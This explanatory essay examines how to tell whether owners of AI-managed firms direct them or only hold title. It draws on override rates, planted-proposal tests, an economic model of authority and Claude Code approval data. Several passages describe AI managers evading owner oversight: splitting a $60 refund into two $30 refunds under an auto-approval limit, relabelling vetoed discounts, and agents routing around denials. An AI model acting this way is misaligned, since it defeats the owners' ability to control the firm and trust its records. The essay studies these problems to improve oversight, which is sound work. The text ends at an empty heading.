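# Tests of whether owners direct AI-managed firms or only hold title to them

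## What separates an owner who directs a firm from one who only holds title to it?

An AI-managed firm is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whatever approval rights people keep. It still has an owner, a person or company that holds legal title to it and takes the profits. Holding title doesn't determine how much the owner influences what the firm does. That influence is hard to judge from outside, because an owner who directs the firm and one who only signs its documents can produce the same paperwork.

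One current example is Steve-001, a network of AI agents that the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI launched in November 2026 to run three small digital businesses it had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns about 3% less than it did at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. These results don't show whether the owner matters, because revenue could double whether or not the owner reads the proposals.

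According to Skyfall AI's launch announcement, a "policy engine" compares each action with an ordered list of rules before the action runs. Based on the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers, it lets the action run, lets it run and sends a notification, requests approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for instance, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and hold larger ones for approval. That rule is a standing instruction, an order given once that settles later approvals automatically. The owner writes some of the rules, and the system learns others over time.

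An owner's right to say no makes a difference if using it changes what the firm does. Evidence of this would be $20 refunds starting to wait for approval after the owner cut the refund limit to $10, or a price rise that did not happen because the owner turned it down. A long run of approvals would not settle the question either way. Steve sometimes changes how it works without being asked, but that doesn't settle much either. During a website update, two of its agents kept handing the same task back and forth, and Steve rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent now resolves such disputes. The owner played no part in this, but the owner of an ordinary company would not expect to decide who uploads the website either.

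Skyfall owns the three businesses and also wrote Steve, so it can change its manager's code, which someone who only bought the software might be unable to do. Even strong evidence that Skyfall directs its three businesses would therefore be of little help in judging whether other owners direct theirs.

### The counterfactual criterion

A directing owner is one whose wishes change what the firm does. A nominal owner holds legal title and receives the returns, but their wishes don't affect the firm's actions. This distinction builds on an older one between formal authority, the legal or contractual right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A nominal owner usually has extensive formal authority but no real authority. Economists have a mathematical model of how someone can hold one without the other.

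An owner directs a firm, rather than only holding title to it, if the firm would have acted differently had the owner wanted something else.

Suppose two owners each approve all 200 proposals that their AI managers send them in a year. The first approves them because her manager predicts her preferences well. If she turned against discounts, her firm would stop offering them. The second approves them without reading them, and his firm would keep offering discounts even if he turned against them. Only the first owner directs her firm, although their approval records are identical.

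The second owner's AI may be perfectly obedient. For an owner's wish to change a firm's conduct, the owner ordinarily has to form a view, find out that the firm is doing something else, and say so, and then the firm has to comply. If any of these steps fails, for reasons such as the AI's disobedience or the owner's inattention, the owner is nominal on that matter. But if a manager anticipates its owner's wishes well, the owner can skip most of these steps and still direct the firm.

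Influence comes in degrees and varies by subject. An owner may direct prices but have only nominal control over hiring, so a careful assessor would state which decisions a verdict covers. The "something else" must also be something the firm could lawfully and feasibly do, so an owner is not a figurehead just because the manager refuses to commit fraud.

Nobody can observe the criterion directly in a single decision, because the firm acts only once, under the wishes the owner actually has. Any practical test must therefore either look for indirect signs or deliberately create a comparison case in which the owner's wishes differ.

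### AI-managed firms in 2026

Few such firms are publicly known, and most are experiments. In July, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) described the plan for Skyfall's experiment, which was to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let the AI run pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank. By November, Skyfall had three businesses and had set aside $2 million to acquire five more.

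Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money and tools, has a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. An agent called Luna runs the shop, Andon Market, which opened in April 2026. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing, customers and vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An agent called Mona runs the café, which is billed as a "controlled experiment", according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) reports that the company itself, not Luna, formally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

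The third case is only a proposal. Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company's day-to-day affairs, and a single member (the owner) would supply the capital, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Both writers are advocates: Nay runs the company leading the state's partnership with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. AICs could operate only inside a supervised 30-month trial programme. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). On 19 November the proposal was still a draft that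 nobody had introduced in the state legislature, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

Skyfall and Andon Labs are poor guides to how a typical owner would behave. They bought or opened these businesses to watch what the AI does, so they have much more reason to pay attention than an owner who wants only the income.

### Setting goals, rejecting proposals, replacing the manager

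An owner can influence a firm in three ways: by setting its goals, rejecting particular proposals, or replacing the manager. An owner may have one of these powers without the others, as the Delaware draft illustrates.

The 2 June draft of the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) gives the member a good deal of control over goals. The member may amend the company's statement of purpose at any time and change the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The member may also see any record the company keeps.

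The draft gives the member much less power to reject proposals. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", puts that agent in charge of managing the business, and contains no express veto over single decisions. It is debatable whether a member could add a veto through the operating agreement, the contract between member and company. The agent must comply with that agreement, but the agreement cannot change the section that puts the agent in charge. A member of an AIC might therefore never receive a proposal to reject. Someone looking only at vetoes would find none and might conclude that the owner was nominal, even if the owner had recently rewritten the company's purpose.

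The member's powers to replace the agent are strong but blunt. The member may dissolve the company at any time, and applicants to the programme must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent. If the company has no agent, the member must run it and appoint a new one within 30 days. Replacing a manager changes a firm's conduct only if the successor would behave differently, so an owner choosing among AI agents that all run a shop in much the same way has less influence than the right to choose suggests.

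In the draft's trial programme, the owner of an AIC would always be another company, acting through a human "member representative". The draft's general definition of a member covers both individuals and companies, but only an "entity" may apply to the trial, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person's wishes would therefore have to pass through the owning company before they reached the AI.

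Control over which decisions reach the owner matters as much as the owner's right to reject them. At Skyfall's businesses the policy engine sorts decisions, partly by rules the owner wrote, while at Andon Market the manager seems to do much of the sorting itself. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, the AI manager replied to someone who had asked for logs showing which decisions were human and which were the AI's. It wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and that it asks "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. If that is accurate, the owners hear about the decisions the AI finds hard, which may not be the ones they would object to. A decision log (a record of each proposal, who approved or rejected it, when, and what followed) would be far better evidence than the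 manager's own description.

An owner can leave most decisions to a manager and still direct the firm. Suppose someone buys a bakery, tells the manager to keep it organic and closed on Sundays, and goes abroad for a year. If one phone call would open the bakery on Sundays, the owner still directs it, at least on that question. Delegation starts to become nominal ownership when the call would no longer change anything, or when the owner no longer knows enough to make it. In the second case, the owner may still have full formal authority. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates this with an AI that hands you a remote control to the universe but does not tell you what the buttons do.

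### Why the distinction matters

Much of the interest in nominal ownership comes from people who think humans could lose control of the economy without a dramatic takeover. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental progress in AI could cause this. They say economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because people hold explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choices, and partly because these systems could not run without people. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, it weakens both those controls and the systems' dependence on people. Those who resist the pressure to hand over more to AI, they argue, will eventually lose out to those who do not. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent and could amount to an existential catastrophe,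 and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

By this argument, the owner of a single firm matters more when AI manages it. Human staff informally check a company because they can refuse, complain or quit. An AI-managed firm with two shop assistants has lost most of that check, so it depends more on the owner's explicit control. If owners also held only title, people would legally own the economy but have no say in what it did.

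One reply is that people do not need a say. Retirees live comfortably on investments they do not manage, and in an economy run by AIs everyone with legally protected property might do the same. Nominal ownership would be enough as long as the returns kept coming, but that is a lot to assume. The Delaware draft lets either the AI agent or the member decide to pay out profits, so the member has a formal right to the money whether or not the agent agrees. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would hold up if owners had lost all real authority over their firms, and perhaps over the legislatures that protect property.

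Their argument also shows a limit of the counterfactual criterion. An owner might be able to make a firm slower and more cautious, but know that a competitor would then take its customers within the year. Under the criterion, this owner directs the firm, because the firm would obey. The owner still has very little practical choice, which a test of obedience would not reveal.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI adoption, such as the share of code that AI writes, do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If AI writes everybody's code, people may have lost control of something, or they may simply be getting more done. The objection seems right, and it rules out adoption as a test for AI-managed firms. AI makes most operating decisions in all of them by definition, so adoption would be high whether the owner directs the firm or only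 holds title to it. The essay suggests looking instead at whether people can predict what the system will do, what they say in interviews, and whether they approve the AI's decisions without real scrutiny, which can be tested by sending them examples they ought to flag.

### The signals

Researchers have hardly begun to test whether owners direct AI-managed firms or only hold title to them. Most of the evidence concerns shareholders, investment clients and people who use AI agents. Six signals can help distinguish the two kinds of owner.

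- The override rate is the share of AI proposals put to the owner that the owner vetoes (rejects) or overrides (rejects and replaces with another decision).
- The catch rate is the share of planted proposals, deliberately bad ones inserted as a check, that the owner rejects.
- Voting records show whether shareholders use the formal say they have, and whether anything changes when they do.
- Time spent on oversight gives a rough idea of whether the owner could have understood what he or she approved.
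- The portfolio gap is the difference between a delegated portfolio, which an adviser or AI chooses for the owner, and an owner-directed portfolio, which the owner chooses, or would choose, without that help.
- The preference-shift test comes closest to the criterion itself, since it checks whether the firm's conduct changes when the owner's wishes do, ideally with instructions that a researcher has assigned at random.

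## What does a low override rate show?

Computing an override rate takes little more than a list of proposals and the owner's answers. If the owner of an online shop received 200 proposals last year and turned down six, her override rate was 3%.

A low override rate may come from an owner's inattention or from a manager that predicts its owner's wishes well, as with the two owners who each approved 200 proposals. The assessor's counting method can also change the rate more than the owner's behaviour does.

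### How counting changes the rate

The override rate depends on which proposals reach the owner. An AI that asks about every $20 refund keeps the rate low, because almost nobody would refuse those requests. If the owner then lets small refunds through automatically, the assessor divides the same six vetoes by far fewer proposals, so the rate rises even though the owner reads no more carefully than before.

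*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. Its 113 participants were US residents without software backgrounds, not owners of firms. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. For another group, a language model approved eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Yan's averages imply that people who reviewed every action rejected about 27% of them, while people who reviewed the filtered list rejected about 41%. Yet the filtered group was no better at stopping unrequested actions, blocking 54% of them against 60% in the group that saw everything.

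A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing instructions in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. These participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% for people who saw every action and 46% for people who saw the filtered list. Part of the gap comes from the counting. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions before anyone saw a prompt, so those refusals don't appear among the rejections. If they did, the group's refusal rate for unrequested actions would rise from 33% to 40%, which is still the lowest of the three. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

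The override rate also depends on how the AI groups its proposals. Most of the 15 agent systems covered by *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask for approval one command or call at a time, but the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan and later asks again about the resulting code. Suppose an AI manager wants to open a second shop, which takes 30 steps, and the owner dislikes only the choice of landlord. If the AI sends her each step separately, she rejects one proposal in 30, or about 3%. If it sends her one plan and she rejects it for the same reason, her override rate is 100%.

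Something similar happens with human managers. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read a year of board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards, which supervise the chief executive on the owners' behalf, voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of decisions. But in 63% of meetings they departed from the chief executive's view in a vote, asked for more information, or took an initiative of their own. The boards therefore look much less passive when their activity is counted by meeting rather than by decision.

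The same minutes contain an important choice that never became a proposal. After one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed about negotiations, picked the new partner himself and then announced his choice as an update. The board had to approve only the legal paperwork, two meetings later. This would appear in an override rate as one more approval. An AI manager that decides which choices to present as proposals and which as updates could keep its owner's override rate low in the same way.

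An assessor can also weight proposals by their stakes. If an owner receives 98 supply orders of $100 each, a $10,200 advertising contract and a $40,000 lease, and rejects only the lease, her unweighted override rate is 1%. Weighted by money, it is 67%, since the lease makes up $40,000 of the $60,000 at issue. The weighted figure describes her influence better here, but money is a crude measure of what matters. Publishing customers' complaints online costs almost nothing, yet many owners would care more about that than about the lease. Letting the AI assign the weights would give it another way to influence the result.

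Finally, a veto does not always stop what the owner objected to. AI agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies them permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Someone who stops an agent from reading a password file may have meant to rule out anything that needs the password, but the agent may take the refusal to cover only that file. If an owner rejects four versions of a price rise and approves the fifth out of weariness, the override rate is 80%, but the price still goes up. To find out whether vetoes have any effect, an assessor has to check what the firm did after each one.

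### What Claude Code users reject

Some of the largest data sets on how people respond to an AI's proposals come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. They cover software users, not owners of AI-managed firms. These users mostly approve or reject computer commands, which are much narrower than business decisions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether Claude may take a particular action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate means that many people click without reading, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. In its own experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands it had planted, which supports that view. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to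 hold it, because the announcement argued for replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

The contrast between prompts and plans fits with how users and Claude divide decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, which commands to run), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These shares are rough because they depend on the model's judgement of which decisions were meaningful and who made them.

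Permission prompts mostly concern execution, so a user can decide what to build, approve every command, and have a rejection rate near zero. An override rate likewise does not capture an owner's choice of goals. The Delaware owner, for example, rewrites the company's purpose but never receives a proposal to override.

People who know the subject well don't seem to steer each action more closely, either. Anthropic found that each instruction set off about 12 actions in sessions where the user appeared to be an expert at the task, compared with about five for novices. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so anyone using human input per action to judge who was getting what they wanted would have ranked these users in roughly the wrong order.

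People supervise AI differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of Claude's work).

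Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input. And because the product required manual approval by default at the time, part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting.

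If Anthropic is right, some users who have stopped rejecting prompts are still supervising in a way that counting prompts doesn't measure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the related hypothesis that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. But simply adding interruptions to vetoes would be misleading, because users interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's February data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% came from users who had changed their requirements.

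People can make real decisions without rejecting anything. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An owner whose AI manager regularly sends her two or three options could have a great deal of influence by choosing among them and still have an override rate of zero.

### When approval becomes automatic

Most of the prompts behind the 97% figure are now disappearing. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another default. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action in the user's place, allowing acceptable actions and blocking risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty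 in a session. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on several plans.

Many users had already turned off some prompts, so the 97% covers only those that remained. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some kinds of commands run without asking. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. People presumably turned off the prompts they always approved, so the share of all actions they were happy with may have been higher than 97%.

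When some actions are approved automatically, the override rate depends on which actions an assessor counts. Suppose an AI manager proposes 1,000 actions in a month. A standing instruction approves 950 of them, the other 50 go to the owner, and she rejects ten. She has overridden 20% of the proposals put to her, but only 1% of all the proposals. Neither figure is much use without the other, or without knowing what the standing instruction approved. The 50 proposals are also unrepresentative, because the rules selected them for being large, risky or unusual.

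It also matters who wrote the standing instruction. At Skyfall's businesses, the owner writes some of the policy engine's rules, so an automatic approval may carry out the owner's own decision. But a Claude Code user who never opened the settings has an approval policy that Anthropic set by changing a default. The same goes for refusals. According to Anthropic, about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May have included a denial by the classifier. An assessor who counted those denials in a decision log as vetoes would credit the people at Gusto with refusals that a program made without consulting them.

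### Aghion and Tirole's model

A low override rate would be ambiguous even if it were counted perfectly, and a model from economics shows precisely why. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone with the formal right to decide can lose real authority to a subordinate. The model was meant for people in organisations, such as a board and its managers, but an owner and an AI manager can take the same roles.

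At the start, neither the owner nor the manager knows what the possible projects are worth, and at least one project would be a disaster. They investigate separately. The manager learns the value of every project with probability e, and the owner does so with probability E. Raising either probability takes more effort. A manager who has learned the values proposes its own favourite project. An owner who is also informed picks the project she likes best, whatever the manager proposed. An uninformed owner sensibly approves the proposal, because choosing blindly could land her with the disaster, while the manager's favourite may also be hers. When she does, the manager has real authority over that decision.

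In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. One of them gives the owner a profit and the other gives her nothing, and likewise only one of them benefits the manager. The probability that both sides favour the same project is α, the congruence between them. For the owner to override a proposal, she has to be informed, which has probability E, and the proposal has to differ from her own favourite, which has probability 1 − α. The override rate per proposal is therefore

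E × (1 − α).

An owner who is informed about 5% of proposals, and whose manager proposes what she would want 40% of the time, has an override rate of 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. An owner who is informed about every proposal, and whose manager gets it right 97% of the time, has an override rate of 1 × 0.03 = 3%. For every 100 proposals, their situations look like this:

| | Inattentive owner, poor match | Attentive owner, close match |
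|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner is informed (E) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Congruence (α) | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Proposals overridden | 3 | 3 |
| Unwanted proposals approved | 57 | 0 |
| Decisions the owner would have made herself | 43 | 100 |

The attentive and inattentive owners have the same override rate, but the attentive owner gets what she wants every time, while the inattentive owner does less than half the time, and mostly by luck. That override rate also happens to equal the rejection rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

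The formula also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's reading of its figures. People may reject 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts because they read plans more carefully. If congruence were 0.6 for both, people would be informed about 97.5% of plans and 7.5% of prompts. But the gap could equally exist because plans are harder to get right. If people were informed half the time in both cases, congruence would be 0.22 for plans and 0.94 for prompts. Both explanations are probably partly true, but we cannot tell from the two rates alone how much each contributes.

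Being informed, in this sense, takes more than reading the message. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts tend to show a command rather than what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. An owner might therefore study a one-line summary of every proposal and still have an E close to zero.

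So far E has been a fixed number, but in the full model the owner chooses it. She keeps investigating until the benefit of a little more attention no longer covers its cost. Aghion and Tirole write this condition as

(1 − αe)B = g′(E),

where B is the owner's profit from her favourite project and g′(E) is the cost of a little more attention. She investigates more when the stakes are high, and less when the manager is diligent or shares her preferences. Better management therefore lowers the override rate twice over, since there are fewer bad proposals and the owner has less reason to look for them. Suppose the manager always has a proposal (e = 1) and the cost of attention rises with the square of E. Halving the share of unwanted proposals then cuts the override rate to a quarter. If AI managers improve, their owners' override rates could fall steeply even if every owner behaves sensibly.

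This also makes the attentive owner in the table rather unusual. Few people would check everything a manager did if it was right 97% of the time, unless the stakes were very high or checking took very little effort. But a 3% override rate need not come from the inattentive owner, whose behaviour also needs explaining. Her manager is wrong 60% of the time, so she would gain a lot from looking more closely. She might be overloaded. In an extension of the model, one superior oversees several subordinates, and each additional subordinate makes it harder to pay attention. Someone who owns twenty AI-managed firms could end up rubber-stamping decisions in all of them.

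A low override rate may also reflect restraint. A superior may knowingly let stand a decision she would have made differently, saving her interventions for important matters to avoid discouraging her subordinate's initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping because the superior knows what she is giving up. It is less clear that an owner needs to protect an AI's initiative, though a system that learns from rejections might start to propose less.

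The other complication is that an uninformed owner can still have some influence. If she knows that one possible project would lose money, she can refuse to approve anything until the manager proves that its proposal is not that project. This works only if the manager can supply evidence she can check. The log might then record only an approval, even though her refusal to approve without proof kept out the losing project.

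### Vetoes that nobody needs to use

The formula assumes that the manager proposes whatever it prefers, but a subordinate who expects a refusal may not ask. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for this self-censorship.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich had described the same problem in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. One of his examples was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked that officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move. They avoided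 moves that would have caused trouble, so there was little for public opinion to reverse.

An AI manager could anticipate its owner in the same way, from written instructions or from a memory of past refusals. Say an owner vetoes five discount campaigns in January and the AI proposes no more of them. By summer her override rate has dropped to zero, but the firm still doesn't offer discounts because she dislikes them. An assessor who saw only the summer figures might mistake her for a nominal owner.

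Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, reject a similar inference about the US Congress and the regulatory agencies it oversees. People who believed that the agencies had escaped control pointed out that Congress rarely held oversight hearings and gave agency budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention. But Congress would also intervene rarely if the agencies were already doing what it wanted, or if it waited for complaints before acting.

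Friedrich's rule starts from at least one observed case in which somebody forced a reversal, and infers that the same person's influence probably extends beyond the reversals themselves. Without that starting point, if many vetoes were evidence of influence and a lack of vetoes was evidence of even more, no record could ever show that the owner lacked influence. A manager that has never received a refusal or an instruction has much less to anticipate. So a single well-documented override, after which the firm changed what it did, may be better evidence of direction than a year's average override rate.

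An AI manager can also use its predictions of the owner's vetoes to get around her. If it expects her to refuse a $60 refund, it might issue two refunds of $30, which fall under the limit for automatic approval, or describe a discount as a "loyalty adjustment". Vetoes would become rarer in this case too, but she would be losing influence. The manager was following her wishes if the discounts stopped along with the proposals, but avoiding her if they continued under another name.

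Human managers can also discourage a veto. In two of the companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed substantial cuts. One board demanded a new budget, and its disagreement was recorded. In the other company, the chief executive told the directors that he regarded their interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved the budget unchanged. The second board had seen the problem and formed a view, so it was much more engaged than an owner who never reads the proposals, but the voting record doesn't distinguish the two.

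### Reading the rate by itself

If an owner rejects a proposal only when she knows she would have chosen something else, her override rate cannot be higher than either the share of proposals she was informed about or the share she did not want. Both limits hold even if she is good at picking out the suspicious proposals and ignores the rest, in which case the formula E × (1 − α) would be wrong.

These limits are informative for an owner who rejected 39% of proposals. She must have understood at least 39% of them and wanted at most 61%. For an owner who rejected 3%, the limits are 3% and 97%, which rule out almost nothing. A high rate is therefore decent evidence that an owner pays attention, but a low rate is only weak evidence that she doesn't. A high rate doesn't show that the arrangement works well, since it also means that her manager often proposes things she doesn't want. The calculation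 fails if she rejects proposals at random or turns down every tenth one to look diligent.

Even if we knew both E and α, we could not tell whether congruence was high because the AI responds to its owner's wishes or because its goals happen to match them. An AI that pursues profit will suit an owner who wants profit, whether or not it would change course if her wishes changed.

The override rate is more useful when an assessor can track it over time, along with the number of proposals, the rules that decide approvals automatically, and the outcome of each veto. A falling rate is a worse sign if the AI is also making more decisions without asking than if the owner still sees the same kinds of proposals. But even a detailed record of vetoes can't show whether an owner agrees with the proposals or isn't paying attention. The assessor needs a separate measure of attention, and the most direct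 way to get one is to send the owner some proposals that she should reject.

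## Do owners catch proposals planted to be wrong?

An owner's catch rate, the share of planted proposals she rejects, can serve as a separate measure of her attention. Researchers have so far tried versions of this test on software testers, airport staff and users of a simulated AI assistant, but not on owners of AI-managed firms.

### Running the test

An assessor testing the owner of an online tea shop, for example, first asks her to write down her priorities specifically enough that a proposal could break them. She might write that the shop must never sell customers' details, borrow money or stock tea that isn't organic. The assessor then writes proposals that each plainly break one of these rules, such as renting the customer list to an advertiser for $2,000 a month.

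The text the owner sees has to contain the offending detail. If it mentions only "a new marketing partnership", her approval is better evidence that the summary was inadequate than that she was inattentive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise distinguishes whether people can access the relevant clues from whether they notice them.

Next, the assessor mixes the planted proposals with real ones, in the same format and at unpredictable times, and makes sure that approving one has no effect. The AI manager shouldn't learn from the owner's answers, since it never made these proposals. The assessor then counts the rejections, shows the owner the planted proposals and asks whether she still objects to them. An approval that she stands by isn't really a miss, though an embarrassed owner may falsely claim that she wanted the advertiser's money.

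### Working out congruence from two rates

The override rate is E × (1 − α), where E is the chance that the owner is informed and α is congruence. A planted proposal has no congruence, because the assessor wrote it to be something she wouldn't choose. With α at zero, the formula reduces to E, so the catch rate estimates how often she is informed. Her override rate on the real proposals then gives the congruence:

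α = 1 − (override rate ÷ catch rate).

Suppose the owner overrides 3% of the real proposals and catches 15% of the planted ones. Then 1 − α is 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.2, and congruence is 0.8. She doesn't want 20 of every 100 real proposals, but she stops three of those and approves the other 17. The attentive and inattentive owners compared earlier also had override rates of 3%, but their catch rates would have been 100% and 5%.

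This calculation assumes that she is as likely to notice a planted problem as a real one. If the planted problems are easier to notice, it overstates the AI's congruence. For example, if she catches 15% of the planted proposals but would notice only 5% of the real ones she objects to, congruence is 1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4, and she approves 57 unwanted proposals in every 100, not 17.

### What people have caught

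The largest test of people supervising an AI agent is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

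The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (give or take about two percentage points for chance). They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions, but it fits the idea that approving becomes a habit. The timing of a planted proposal therefore matters. If an assessor always planted proposals at the top of the list, an owner who reads her first ten messages each morning and approves the rest unread would look very attentive.

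An assessor needs the catch rate and the rejection rate from the same owner. Combining the testers' 13.6% catch rate with the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject gives a congruence of 0.78, which would mean that more than a fifth of the commands users see are unwanted. That is hard to believe if most commands are routine, as Anthropic thinks. The rates come from different people, and users probably look harder at commands that affect their own work than testers did at commands that affected nobody's.

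People did much better in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant. They caught 33% to 60% of the unrequested actions that reached them, depending on the permission design. Their task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language and seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, whereas each tester faced only one dangerous command in a whole session.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 84% to 100% of the people who saw the request agreed. Far fewer (21% to 48%) let it post publicly that they were travelling. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people may have been glad of the help. An assessor should therefore write planted proposals that conflict with the owner's stated priorities.

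One of Yan's exploratory analyses comes close to testing this. Before the simulated day began, participants said how an assistant should handle several kinds of action. In the group that wrote standing instructions, 56 of the requests to approve actions participants hadn't asked for involved something the same person had said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of them, or 43%. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, but we can't tell from the study whether they did or were just not paying attention.

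Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, even those in the group that let the most unrequested actions through. Asking owners how in control they feel is therefore a poor substitute for the test.

### Airports and laboratories

Airports have long tested their staff with planted items. In a method called threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the item was planted. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that US screeners who spot less than a target percentage of the planted items in a month must take extra training. The government keeps the target secret. It also runs covert tests, about 6,500 a year at the time, in which people try to carry prohibited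 items through a checkpoint.

Screeners at a European airport who caught more of the fictional items planted in their work were also more likely to catch physical items in covert tests, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Their four years of data covered 728 screeners, about 1.2 million fictional items and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional items had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

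That is encouraging for planted proposals, but screeners found the fictional items easier, catching a larger share of them than the roughly 79% they caught of the physical items. In another part of this research, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. The scores therefore seem better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real threats each would miss. Scores also rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the stock images. An owner could similarly come to recognise the style of an assessor's planted proposals.

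Clinical laboratories face a weaker kind of test. US laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they don't know, and CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services* require them to handle these samples exactly like patients' specimens. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition* (2025), the analyst and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the laboratory did so. They could hardly sign without knowing which samples were tests, so the results measure how well a laboratory performs when it knows it is being tested. Sending an owner proposals marked "exercise" would likewise measure how well the owner reviews proposals during a known test.

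### Apollo Research's proposal

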